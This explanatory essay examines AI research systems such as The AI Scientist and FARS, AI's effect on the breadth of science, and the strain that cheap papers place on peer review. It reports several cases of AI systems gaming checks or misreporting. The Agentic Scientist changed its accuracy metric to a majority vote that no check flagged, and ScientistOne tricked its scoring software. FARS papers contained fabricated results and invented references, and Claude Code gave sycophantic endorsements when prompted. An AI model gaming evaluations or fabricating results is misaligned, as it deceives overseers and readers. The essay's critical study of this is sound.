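Ha and co-authors report that a paper made with an early version of the system was accepted for a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The conference has a higher standard than a workshop, but the paper is not evidence of what the system can do alone, and Ha and co-authors present it as the work of researchers using a tool. It concerns error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the usual step of passing errors backwards through them. People chose the topic, set the rules that a valid method had to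 follow, picked the benchmarks and applied the best method to a new kind of task themselves.

Before submission, the team checked the code, results and references by hand. They added text equal to 17.5% of the manuscript's length and cut 10.7%. Some of these changes corrected the kind of faults that critics had found in The AI Scientist's papers. The draft claimed that the new method significantly outperformed a standard one when the results were about equal. Several of its citations did not support the sentences they followed, and it left out the original work on error diffusion. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The team then made larger changes for the published version, adding 32.8% and cutting 15.6%.

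The system has also produced useful results without this help. One project started from a method that stores a long document in small add-ons to a language model, so the model can answer questions without rereading the text. The method tended to confuse facts from different parts of a document. The Agentic Scientist found that choosing the add-on to suit the question raised accuracy to 98%, while no other kind of change it tried got above 52%. The test used artificial documents with a few planted facts, so the improvement may be smaller on real ones.

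In another project, the system improved a procedure for training a language model to solve mathematics problems, raising accuracy on unseen problems from 48% to as much as 68%. It did this by combining already published techniques, which is good engineering but not an original idea.

The same project exposed a gap in the checks. In two of three runs with one coding agent, the system changed how it measured accuracy. It scored the majority vote of several answers to each problem instead of a single answer, which raises the score without improving the training. The checklist had no rule against this, and neither the scoring program nor the checking agents flagged it. The researchers found the change when they read the programs themselves.

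They sensibly conclude that people still have to inspect results that pass every check. They also concede that the Automated Reviewer is only a stand-in for expert review, that none of their measures captures novelty, and that only the error diffusion paper went to outside reviewers. The system does not explicitly search the literature until it writes the paper, later than either version of The AI Scientist did. Its agents often look things up on the web anyway, but the late search is a strange step back for a line of systems that critics had faulted for missing earlier work.

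### Why progress is clearest where a computer can check the result

Some of the scepticism of 2024 and 2025 about what AI can contribute to research is out of date. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the 2026 model of that name, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

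AI has also overtaken experts at some kinds of experimental work. *TasteVal* (2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended, scored problems in AI research. The models had to design experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

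These results seem hard to reconcile with the near-random choices in TASTE. The tests used different models, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. In *TasteVal*, the model worked on a problem someone had already chosen, and it could use the result of each experiment to judge whether it was making progress. In TASTE, it had to decide which of two projects was worth doing, with no result to learn from.

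With a reliable check, developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. A finished system can also make many attempts and keep only those that pass. In mathematics, software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it hardly matters how many failed proofs came before.

An unreliable check removes much of this advantage. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which five are good. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would keep about four of the good papers and 49 of the bad ones, so fewer than one in 12 of the papers it kept would be good. Writing more papers would not improve that proportion. If the system also revised its papers to raise their scores, the proportion could fall, because some revisions would exploit the reviewer's mistakes.

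Even an exact check covers only what its designers thought to measure. The Agentic Scientist's majority vote and ScientistOne's trick with the scoring software both satisfied the programs that were supposed to test them. Verifying a proof guarantees that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't assess whether the theorem is interesting.

A program can check only some of the claims in a machine-learning paper. It can confirm that a reference exists, that a reported number matches the log and that the test data do not overlap with the training data. Checking for overlap takes a few lines of code and would have exposed the worst fault in the accepted workshop paper. Developers have already made progress on such faults, and there is good reason to expect more. But no program could have determined whether one small arithmetic task was enough to support a conclusion about neural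 networks, or whether the question was worth 15 hours of computing.

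## Whether automated research narrows science

The concern about narrowing is that thousands of people could use similar systems that keep producing papers on the same few kinds of question. Science could then suffer even if every paper by The AI Scientist were correct.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) contains the best-known version of the argument that automated research narrows science. *Nature* published it five months before Sakana AI released the first version of The AI Scientist.

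### From trust in AI to a monoculture

Messeri and Crockett describe four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate supplies data in place of human participants or measurements, a Quant analyses data, and an Arbiter judges papers. The AI Scientist combines the Oracle, the Quant and the Arbiter in one program.

Their argument starts with why scientists might trust AI. Scientists have more papers than they have time to read and worry about their own biases, and AI tools appear to offer speed and objectivity. In experiments, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective or difficult and when they had a lot of work, conditions that are common in research.

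Trusted tools spread because their users publish more. Questions that suit the tools then become more common and other questions become rarer, a result that Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowing. In their example from the social sciences, the popularity of online studies led researchers to rely more on self-reports, which are easy to collect online, and less on measures of behaviour. With AI, they expect questions that depend on local detail or are hard to express in numbers to become rarer.

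In a monoculture of knowers, science loses viewpoints. Researchers from different backgrounds tend to choose different topics and interpret evidence differently. An AI tool reflects the assumptions of its developers and training data, but because it seems neutral, people may use it in place of a varied group of researchers without noticing what they have lost.

Messeri and Crockett call the mistaken beliefs that hide these losses "illusions of understanding". Scientists may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They may also believe that a tool is objective, or that they understand something because a model predicts it accurately. If everyone in a field works the same way, few people would notice a shared mistake.

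Each step has some support from psychology or the history of science, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. Messeri and Crockett limit their claim to some uses of AI and see little risk in routine tasks or in work that users could do themselves. They also argue that better models could make the problem worse because people would trust them more, so pointing out that newer models write better papers does not answer their criticism.

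In the Deutsche Welle article, Sachs applied the argument to The AI Scientist. A human study involves dozens or hundreds of small decisions, and no two researchers would make them all the same way. When an AI system makes these decisions, people may forget that there was a choice. Iryna Gurevych, whose warning about misplaced trust concerns the first step of the argument, proposed critical thinking as the remedy. That should help people catch errors, but it is less useful against narrowing, because even a very critical reader of one paper cannot see which questions nobody asked.

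### What Hao and colleagues measured

The *Nature* editorial, as reprinted in The Point, bases its worry about narrowing on a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Chicago. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

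They trained BERT, a small language model, to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. On a sample that experts had labelled by hand, the model's F1 score was 0.875, where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, so it probably exists not only because successful people adopt AI.

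To measure breadth, they used another model to convert each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which give it a position in a mathematical space. Papers on similar topics are close together. For a batch of papers with positions p₁ to pₙ and an average position c, they calculated:

knowledge extent = the largest of the distances from c to p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also clustered more tightly around particular problems.

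The study compared batches of papers by knowledge extent, which is a distance, not a count of topics. It therefore doesn't show that each researcher covers fewer topics, as the editorial implies when it says that adopting AI "shrinks the number of topics they study". The study also doesn't establish that science as a whole has narrowed. More than 99% of the papers were not identified as using AI, and a cluster of similar AI papers narrows science only if it replaces broader papers rather than adding to them.

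Hao and colleagues also found 22% less "follow-on engagement" with AI papers, meaning that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other less often. They interpret this as researchers crowding around popular problems and exchanging little with each other. The difference could also arise because AI papers attract citations from more distant fields, whose authors have less reason to cite each other. The study offers some support for this, since an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than their non-AI equivalents.

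The study is only indirect evidence about The AI Scientist. It covers scientists who used AI as a tool, mostly before autonomous research systems existed, and the most common methods were older ones such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. Results from the large language model era were similar, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. The study also excludes computer science, the field in which The AI Scientist works.

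### Whether AI or the choice of data-rich fields is responsible

Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They found that the amount of AI research on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding.

This could be because researchers use AI where there is plenty of data, and data-rich topics were already close together. In that case, AI did not make them narrow. Or the tools, and the citations they bring, may be drawing researchers away from questions with little data. Comparing AI papers with other papers cannot separate these explanations, and both may be partly true.

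Better evidence comes from July 2021, when researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind. This moved basic research towards neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Early-stage drug development has not yet shown the same shift.

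The likely reason is that AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none. If researchers avoid topics that lack data, tools that produce reliable data should spread research out, while tools that depend on existing datasets should concentrate it. The AI Scientist depends on existing datasets, since it downloads public data where it can and runs all its experiments on a computer.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers that use AI are 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for new combinations of existing knowledge. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because many papers can each combine two distant fields and still resemble each other. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental work and only highly capable AI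 leads scientists to pursue more novel research. If the models are right, results from older tools may not predict the effect of newer ones.

### How varied machine-generated ideas are

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested five idea-generating programs, including The AI Scientist's method. They ran each program with five language models and gave it sets of five related papers from 155 research areas. The programs generated 219,655 ideas, and all their prompts asked for novelty.

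Breadth here means the average distance between ideas in the same research area, with 0 for identical ideas. AI-generated ideas averaged 0.554 and human papers 0.599, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. The AI Scientist's method scored 0.548, almost the same as the 0.546 for simply asking a model for an idea. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, had the lowest breadth, at 0.518.

Only 10.5% of the ideas included a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method. Many human papers also apply a new method to an old question, so these figures are less damning than they sound. Style may account for some of the gap in breadth, because the measure is based on text and language models tend to phrase their proposals alike. But the gap appeared with every program and every model, and in 11 of 12 scientific fields.

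*IdeaTaste* suggests that the diversity of AI-written research proposals depends heavily on who chooses the topic. The researchers had each model write 300 proposals in each of four areas, first with a free choice of topic and then with assigned topics. They summarised each proposal under five headings, including its problem, approach and research plan, and counted how many of these it shared with similar proposals. A diversity score of 100 means the proposals had nothing in common under these headings. The table gives the scores for two of the models.

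| Source of ideas | Machine learning systems, free choice | Machine learning systems, assigned topics | Automated research, free choice | Automated research, assigned topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9 | 74.3 | 18.0 | 59.1 |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6 | 82.8 | 38.4 | 80.3 |
| Human papers | 85.0 | – | 87.5 | – |

When the models chose their own topics, they repeatedly produced the same ideas. Assigning topics removed much of the repetition, but the variety came from the researchers' list of topics, which was based on the existing literature. Thousands of people who each gave The AI Scientist their own topic would therefore probably get more varied papers than one company that let it choose.

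More variety does not necessarily mean more good ideas. Reviewers scored the proposals' expected success out of 100. Proposals that resembled a human paper scored 15 points below human work, and those with no human counterpart scored 26 points below. The unusual proposals were mostly weaker, so a system that simply sought out neglected ideas could end up with many poor ones.

Training can also broaden what a model proposes. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained for originality. Its score for covering different research approaches rose from 0.738 to 0.943, or about 1.4 extra categories out of seven. The measure is therefore coarse, but the result suggests that the narrowness can be reduced.

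AI agents may be more varied when they are given a question but not a method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code ran 1,058 analyses and Codex ran 359, while a sample of 20 human teams ran 342.

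Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it. Codex produced as many analyses as the human teams, but by the study's own similarity scores, its analyses were more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the median score was 0.70 for pairs of Codex analyses, compared with about 0.45 for pairs of human analyses and pairs of Claude Code analyses.

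Varied methods also did not guarantee independent conclusions. When prompted for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code endorsed it in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates barely changed.

### The claim of diverse ideas

Yamada and colleagues write that both versions of The AI Scientist produce "diverse ideas". The system's archive of earlier ideas and its novelty check should both help keep its ideas diverse.

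An archive of earlier ideas can make the ideas within one run differ, but it doesn't separate the ideas of different users. If 100 laboratories start from the same theme, each begins with its own archive and may fill it with much the same ideas. Lu and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, when separate runs often produced very similar ideas.

Sharing an archive between users might not help much. In another part of *IdeaTaste*, agents with assigned topics could look up an earlier group's proposals. For the two models in the table, this changed the diversity score by between −2 and +5 points compared with assigning topics alone. Tang and Yang's results provide little evidence about the archive, because each of their runs produced only one idea.

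The AI Scientist scores ideas one at a time, so its scores cannot show whether research is narrowing. A hundred laboratories could each give the same idea a 9 for novelty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends measuring the whole collection of ideas instead, for example by how much of a field it covers.

### Why many copies may make the same mistake

A standard formula shows why shared errors matter. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error variance of σ², a measure of how far its estimate typically falls from the truth, and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is:

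σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten studies reduce the variance to 0.1σ². If ρ is 0.2, 1,000 studies reduce it only to about 0.2σ², so ten independent studies would be more reliable than 1,000 with partly shared errors.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of models and 60% in another, about double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models agreed more often. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, although a few such cases may be mistakes in the answer key.

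Automated research could narrow science partly because the models learn from much of the same text. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that this text is mostly English-language, Western and mainstream, so AI agents tend to favour well-known methods and highly cited papers. They may miss a relevant study in another language or a regional journal.

Studies that share an error can appear to confirm each other. If a second laboratory had used the same system and it had misplaced the penalty in the same way as in the accepted workshop paper, readers would have seen two studies that agreed.

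*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, as AI does more of the research, knowledge first grows because there are more studies, then declines because extra studies cannot remove shared errors. A mix of human and AI work gives the best result, with less AI in mature fields that already have many studies. The model assumes that AI works faster than humans and makes more correlated errors, so it does not establish how much AI a real field should use.

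Using several language models is probably only a partial remedy. Tang and Yang found that ideas from different models were an average of 0.570 apart, less than the 0.599 for human papers. An independent check would need new data or separately written code, preferably from someone who had not seen the first version.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) tests other remedies in a simulation of 100 researchers. Each researcher made 20 yes-or-no decisions about a project, and the value of each decision depended on several of the others. AI could advise on ten of the decisions.

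In the first test, the AI recommended the most successful researcher's choices to everyone, which reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average. The AI still improved results when its ten decisions were largely independent of the rest and people used it in moderation. Otherwise it helped little or did harm, because choices that worked for the most successful researcher did not suit other projects. Groups with broad expertise often gained at first but ended up worse off than without AI.

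Recommendations chosen at random from the top tenth of researchers helped only when the decisions were largely independent. Advice tailored to each project helped in a much wider range of cases, especially when researchers spent their own time on the decisions that AI did not cover. But the simulated adviser could always identify the single change that would help each project most, which no real system can do.

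*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that funders could also reward unpopular directions. It adds that cautious grant committees can produce monocultures too, and that researchers disagree about how large the risk from AI is. Even if automated research is not perfectly varied, it could still improve on a field where everyone already follows the same funding.

### Who will learn to supervise the systems

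The *Nature* editorial also asks what will happen to early-career researchers if machines do the tasks that train them. Much of what those tasks teach is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. A researcher who has debugged many experiments may sense that a result is too good to be true before they can explain why. Supervising The AI Scientist takes this judgement, since many of its worst faults are in the code.

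Hao and colleagues report that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior researchers, compared with 2.89 in other teams, or 31% fewer. They had only 11% fewer established researchers. But junior researchers who used AI were more likely than others to go on to lead projects, and did so sooner. Beginners may therefore find fewer places on teams, though those who get one may have better prospects.

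One reply to the worry is that people shift their skills to other work. Calculators made mental arithmetic less important and left people more time to decide what to calculate. Researchers who no longer write routine code could likewise spend more time choosing questions and designing tests, the parts of research that AI currently does worst. The faster careers that Hao and colleagues found fit this view, but someone who becomes a leader sooner has not necessarily learned as much.

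The comparison with a calculator is weaker for a system that makes frequent mistakes. People can rely on a calculator without checking its arithmetic, but someone has to check The AI Scientist's code, and that takes skills its users might stop practising. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own expertise, where they are also less able to judge it, and that students overestimate what they know after answering questions with its help. Trainees could keep some of the practice by rebuilding a few of the system's experiments with their own code, which would also provide an independent check that another run of the same system cannot.

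## Cheap papers and the limited supply of peer reviewers

The AI Scientist writes a paper in hours, but an expert still has to read it before anyone can rely on it. Reviewing is slow and mostly unpaid, and only people who know a field can do it well. If papers become much cheaper to produce while reviewing takes as much work as before, reviewers may soon have more papers than they can check properly.

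### What 100 cheap papers would cost the reviewers

Suppose an author generates 100 papers at Clune's estimate of $140 each and submits them all to a conference, where three reviewers each spend four hours on every paper. The author pays 100 × $140 = $14,000. The reviewers work for 100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work. At $50 an hour, their time would be worth $60,000, none of which the author pays.

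A low price also changes which papers are worth submitting. On the same assumptions, the average cost of getting one paper accepted depends on the chance of acceptance:

| Chance of acceptance | Author's cost per accepted paper | Reviewers' time per accepted paper |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $200 | 17 hours |
| 25% | $560 | 48 hours |
| 5% | $2,800 | 240 hours |
| 1% | $14,000 | 1,200 hours |

If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, an author needs 20 attempts, on average, to get one accepted. A student who spends a semester on each paper would take ten years, and few people would try. An author with an automated system could make 20 attempts in under two weeks.

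The example assumes that the author submits every generated paper. The AI Scientist's team discarded most of its manuscripts, which raised the cost of each submission but left the workshop's reviewers with fewer papers to read. The burden on reviewers therefore depends on how carefully authors check papers before submitting them, and authors who generate papers to save time have little reason to check carefully.

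### The warnings

Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things "much worse" and that journals and conferences usually lack tools that reliably detect them. Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago who helped organise the ICBINB workshop, expected the technology to keep improving and saw no way to take it away from people.

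Clune agreed about the near future, predicting "a lot of slop and garbage" that peer review would have to deal with. Clune expects AI to become far better at science than people later on. That would improve the papers, but good papers need reviewing too, so it would help reviewers only if checking also became faster.

The *Nature* editorial that The Point reprinted also raises the concern that a finished paper no longer shows that somebody worked on it for weeks or months, because AI can generate one without that work. People seldom spend that long on an idea they think is worthless, so the effort was a rough sign of a paper's value. It also discouraged people from writing up many weak ideas.

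Universities rely on the same link when they count publications. According to the editorial, nobody has worked out how to treat AI-inflated records in hiring and promotion. If two candidates have three careful papers each and one adds 20 automated papers for $2,800, a committee that counts publications will favour the longer list. The other candidate then has a reason to do the same, even if neither thinks the extra papers are any good.

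Sorin Krammer, a professor of strategy at the University of Southampton, also expects a published paper to become weaker evidence of its author's skill. But in *What Does It Mean Now That AI Is Creating Academic Papers?*, Krammer (2026) sees a possible benefit. If the number of papers stops meaning much, universities may judge researchers by how influential or original their work is, as critics of the present system have long wanted.

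### How fast submissions are growing

AAAI, a large general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 edition, about double the previous year's number. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the submissions came from 75,000 authors and that the programme committee tripled to 28,000 people.

The committee therefore grew faster than the number of papers, so a conference can evidently find more reviewers when it has to, but experts are harder to find. At least two-thirds of the committee's members had not served on it the year before, and Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing.

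Other computing conferences have grown too. ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 for breaching its reviewing rules, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) puts this at about 2% of submissions. That implies roughly 25,000 submissions. For comparison, NeurIPS received fewer than 10,000 papers in 2020, according to the technology site Futurism.

Some conferences have failed to recruit enough reviewers. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) quotes the chairs of CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, describing a "collapse in reviewer recruitment". The organisers of CSCW, a related conference, warned that their peer review "will not be sustainable" without changes.

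The longest record comes from arXiv, an online archive where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post papers, often before peer review. According to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), September submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then doubled again to 40,363 in 2026. Volunteer moderators screen these papers without reviewing them in depth, but the September 2026 submissions still led to almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from October, but still received about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

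### Where the extra papers come from

These totals include papers that people wrote alone, papers they wrote with a chatbot and papers that a machine produced from start to finish. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, tried to separate some of the causes. Contaldi fitted a steady growth trend with a seasonal pattern to arXiv's monthly counts, then searched for the dates at which a change in the growth rate best explained the data. The study did not use programs meant to detect AI-written text, because their accuracy is uncertain and changes as AI models change.

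The first change came in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, from a boom in AI research. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers listed under computer science grew by 24% a year, and the number listed under artificial intelligence by 47%. The number of all other papers grew by 8% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate, so three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in most fields.

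The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after developers released models that can work on a long task with little supervision. The number of papers outside computer science has since been 17% above its earlier trend. Mathematics papers increased the most, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

Fields whose research can be done at a desk generally grew more than experimental ones. In particle physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22% a year, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. One would expect this pattern from a tool that can do calculations but cannot run an accelerator. But the contrast is less certain than it looks, because experimental papers also exceeded their earlier trend, which was nearly flat and noisy.

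In the one survey available, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent, which is another difficulty for this explanation. Contaldi replies that what matters is how well a tool does a field's main task, not how many people have adopted a particular product. The survey also covers use only up to February 2026, before most of the growth in mathematics. The dates and the pattern across fields make AI agents the most likely cause but do not prove it.

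AAAI submissions doubled before this second change, since papers for the 2026 conference arrived in 2025. The growth of AI research, perhaps with some help from chatbots, explains the increase better than autonomous agents do.

Mass submission accounts for only a minority of the extra mathematics papers. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to a larger number of authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The number of people with more than five papers in the month rose from three to 53, and the number of single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. This looks like thousands of people using AI for a paper or two each, rather than a few automated systems producing papers continuously. It does not rule out paper mills, businesses that sell finished manuscripts, because each customer would appear in the data as a separate author.

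Contaldi's own paper falls between chatbot assistance and full automation. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi chose the questions, checked the analysis and stepped in about 60 times, and estimates that the usual methods would have taken at least a working week. The paper still creates the same imbalance for reviewers, who need as long to check it as they would have before.

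The evidence on whether chatbots increase scientists' output is mixed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, reports that scientists who start using language models for writing post between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. Three economists, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, dispute the method. The study dates a scientist's first use of AI to the first month in which a detector flags one of their abstracts as AI-written. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts, someone who posts one such paper in a month has a 5% chance of being flagged, but someone who posts six has a 26% chance. The supposed start date therefore tends to fall in a busy month, which makes output appear to rise when AI use begins. The economists found such a rise even with made-up start dates.

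Contaldi's counts partly support the critics, because gains of that size among many scientists should have raised the totals in other fields before late 2025. The gains could still be real if few people had adopted the tools, or if the extra papers replaced work by others.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, also found little sudden change. They examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. After 2022, about 1,070 of 14,484 common words became clearly more or less frequent, or rose and then fell in frequency, but trends in the papers' structure, length and technical vocabulary mostly continued. The data end just when Contaldi's second change begins, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of agents. Chatbots are now ordinary writing tools, at least in medicine and biology, where *Most biomedical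 publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports how widely they are used.

People can also produce papers in bulk by organising other people. Futurism describes Zhu, a recent Berkeley graduate who claims to have contributed to more than 100 technical papers in a year. Zhu started Algoverse, a 12-week online course for school and college students that costs $3,325 and includes submitting work to AI conferences. Farid, who teaches at Berkeley, said nobody could carefully read 100 technical papers in a year, let alone help write them.

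Fully automated systems account for very few of the submissions whose origin is known. The AI Scientist's team contributed only three. Nobody knows how many other people have submitted such papers without saying so, because there is no reliable way to detect them. Reviewers have less and less time to spare as submissions grow, but the growth so far is not evidence that systems like The AI Scientist are to blame.

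### FARS and the quality of papers in bulk

Some researchers reject the view that more papers are a problem. Avasthi (2026) complains in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that arXiv's limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Avasthi argues that if people can now answer a question in days, the record should grow accordingly, since people still choose the questions and judge the results.

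This objection is strong when the extra papers are good and a person takes responsibility for each one. For papers without such a person, the best evidence comes from FARS, the commercial system whose papers scored highest in Ravideshik and Kejriwal's benchmark. The Singapore start-up Analemma, which makes FARS, ran it in public in February 2026. It completed 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, or about 17 days.

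Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, put the total cost at about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. The team supplied nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents, and let the system choose its own projects. Separate agents proposed each project, planned it, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. More than half of the papers (94) were on other subjects. Analemma released all the papers with their code and logs, including the failures, so they are much better evidence of what a typical automated paper is like than The AI Scientist's three chosen manuscripts.

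Analemma ran into the shortage of reviewers when it tried to get the papers reviewed. It advertised on social media, received 583 applications and selected 88 people, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 papers before. Only 55 of them submitted anything. Although they could pick the papers that interested them, they wrote only 282 usable reviews in 23 days, 57% of the 498 needed for three reviews per paper, and left 26 papers unreviewed. FARS had taken less time to write all the papers.

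Reviewers could give a score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average score was 3.17, and nobody gave more than 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Sixteen of the 140 reviewed papers (11%) averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one review. The other two were among the 95 papers with more than one review.

The scores may be somewhat generous. Analemma told reviewers not to mark papers down for being short and to give full credit for well-tested negative results. Two of the system's six developers are also listed as reviewers. But the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and were instructed to search for misconduct, which may have made some of them stricter than usual.

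The most common complaint, made in 93% of reviews, was about the experiments. Reviewers often said these covered too few datasets or settings to support the claim. The papers scored higher for presentation (2.46 out of 4) than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). Meng and colleagues found the same imbalance in The AI Scientist's papers.

Reviewers also reported integrity problems in 39 papers, 28% of those reviewed. They recorded made-up methods or comparisons in 20 reviews, fabricated results in 16 and invented references in 13. They could find these problems because they had each paper's code, logs and raw results, and instructions to check the paper's claims against them. Reviewers at an ordinary conference rarely do that much checking, and four hours would often not be enough for it.

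The AI Scientist would probably have done worse. Tang and colleagues also used one automated reviewer to score published papers from several systems. It gave FARS an average of 5.00 out of 10 and gave 71 papers by the template-based version of The AI Scientist an average of 2.29. The automated reviewer was clearly lenient, since human reviewers gave the FARS papers an average of 3.23. The AI Scientist's papers were also written by a 2024 language model, but the gap is still large.

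If two FARS papers in 95 are good enough, each acceptable paper costs about $53,000 to produce, which would deter most people who only want a longer list of publications. But if every submission gets three reviews of four hours each, reviewers would work 570 hours for each acceptable paper. Krammer warns that systems like FARS could produce thousands of papers a year, and at its February pace FARS alone would produce about 3,500. Reviewing them would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 23 people.

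### What automated papers add to an old problem

Peer review was under strain long before The AI Scientist. Krammer notes that journal submissions have grown faster than the supply of qualified reviewers for a decade. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a slow decline over several years, with tired reviewers, superficial reviews and more refusals to review. The NeurIPS experiment of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, showed how much a paper's acceptance depended on which reviewers it got.

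This history is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole crisis, but extra papers can still do harm, because a system with no spare capacity copes worst with new demand. Conferences also have fixed dates, so papers cannot wait in a longer queue. If submissions double and the reviewers' total time stays the same, a four-hour review becomes a two-hour review. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that reviewers already work in a hurry, which makes reviews less thorough and less fair, and weakens checks on whether others could reproduce the results.

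When a field grows because more people join it, the newcomers can eventually review papers as well as write them, but automation adds papers without adding people. In Contaldi's mathematics data, there were 2.1 different authors per paper in September 2025 and 1.65 a year later. If each paper needed three reviews and the authors shared the work equally, each author's load would have risen 27%, from 1.4 reviews to 1.8. The increase for experienced mathematicians may be larger, since some of the new authors may not be ready to review. One person using a fully automated system could add hundreds of papers without reviewing any.

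Reviewers can also no longer use clumsy prose to decide which papers need less attention. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with higher peer-review ratings in papers written without AI, but with lower ratings in papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Researchers with weak results may rely on AI more, so this need not mean that AI makes research worse. Mathijs de Vaan, who led the study, told AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the change creates a "really important and challenging problem" for people who evaluate science. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will look at the author's reputation and university instead, which would hurt unknown researchers, including those whom language models had helped to write better English.

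Many of the worst faults in automated papers, such as the overlap between training and test data in the accepted workshop paper, also take time to find. Human authors make such mistakes too, but they usually know their own experiments well enough to answer a reviewer's questions. Someone who submits a generated paper may know no more about it than the reviewer.

Reviewers also get less in return. A good review teaches a student something that improves the next paper. The AI Scientist's language models do not change between papers, so a reviewer's comments do not affect its later work unless a person rewrites the prompts or the code.

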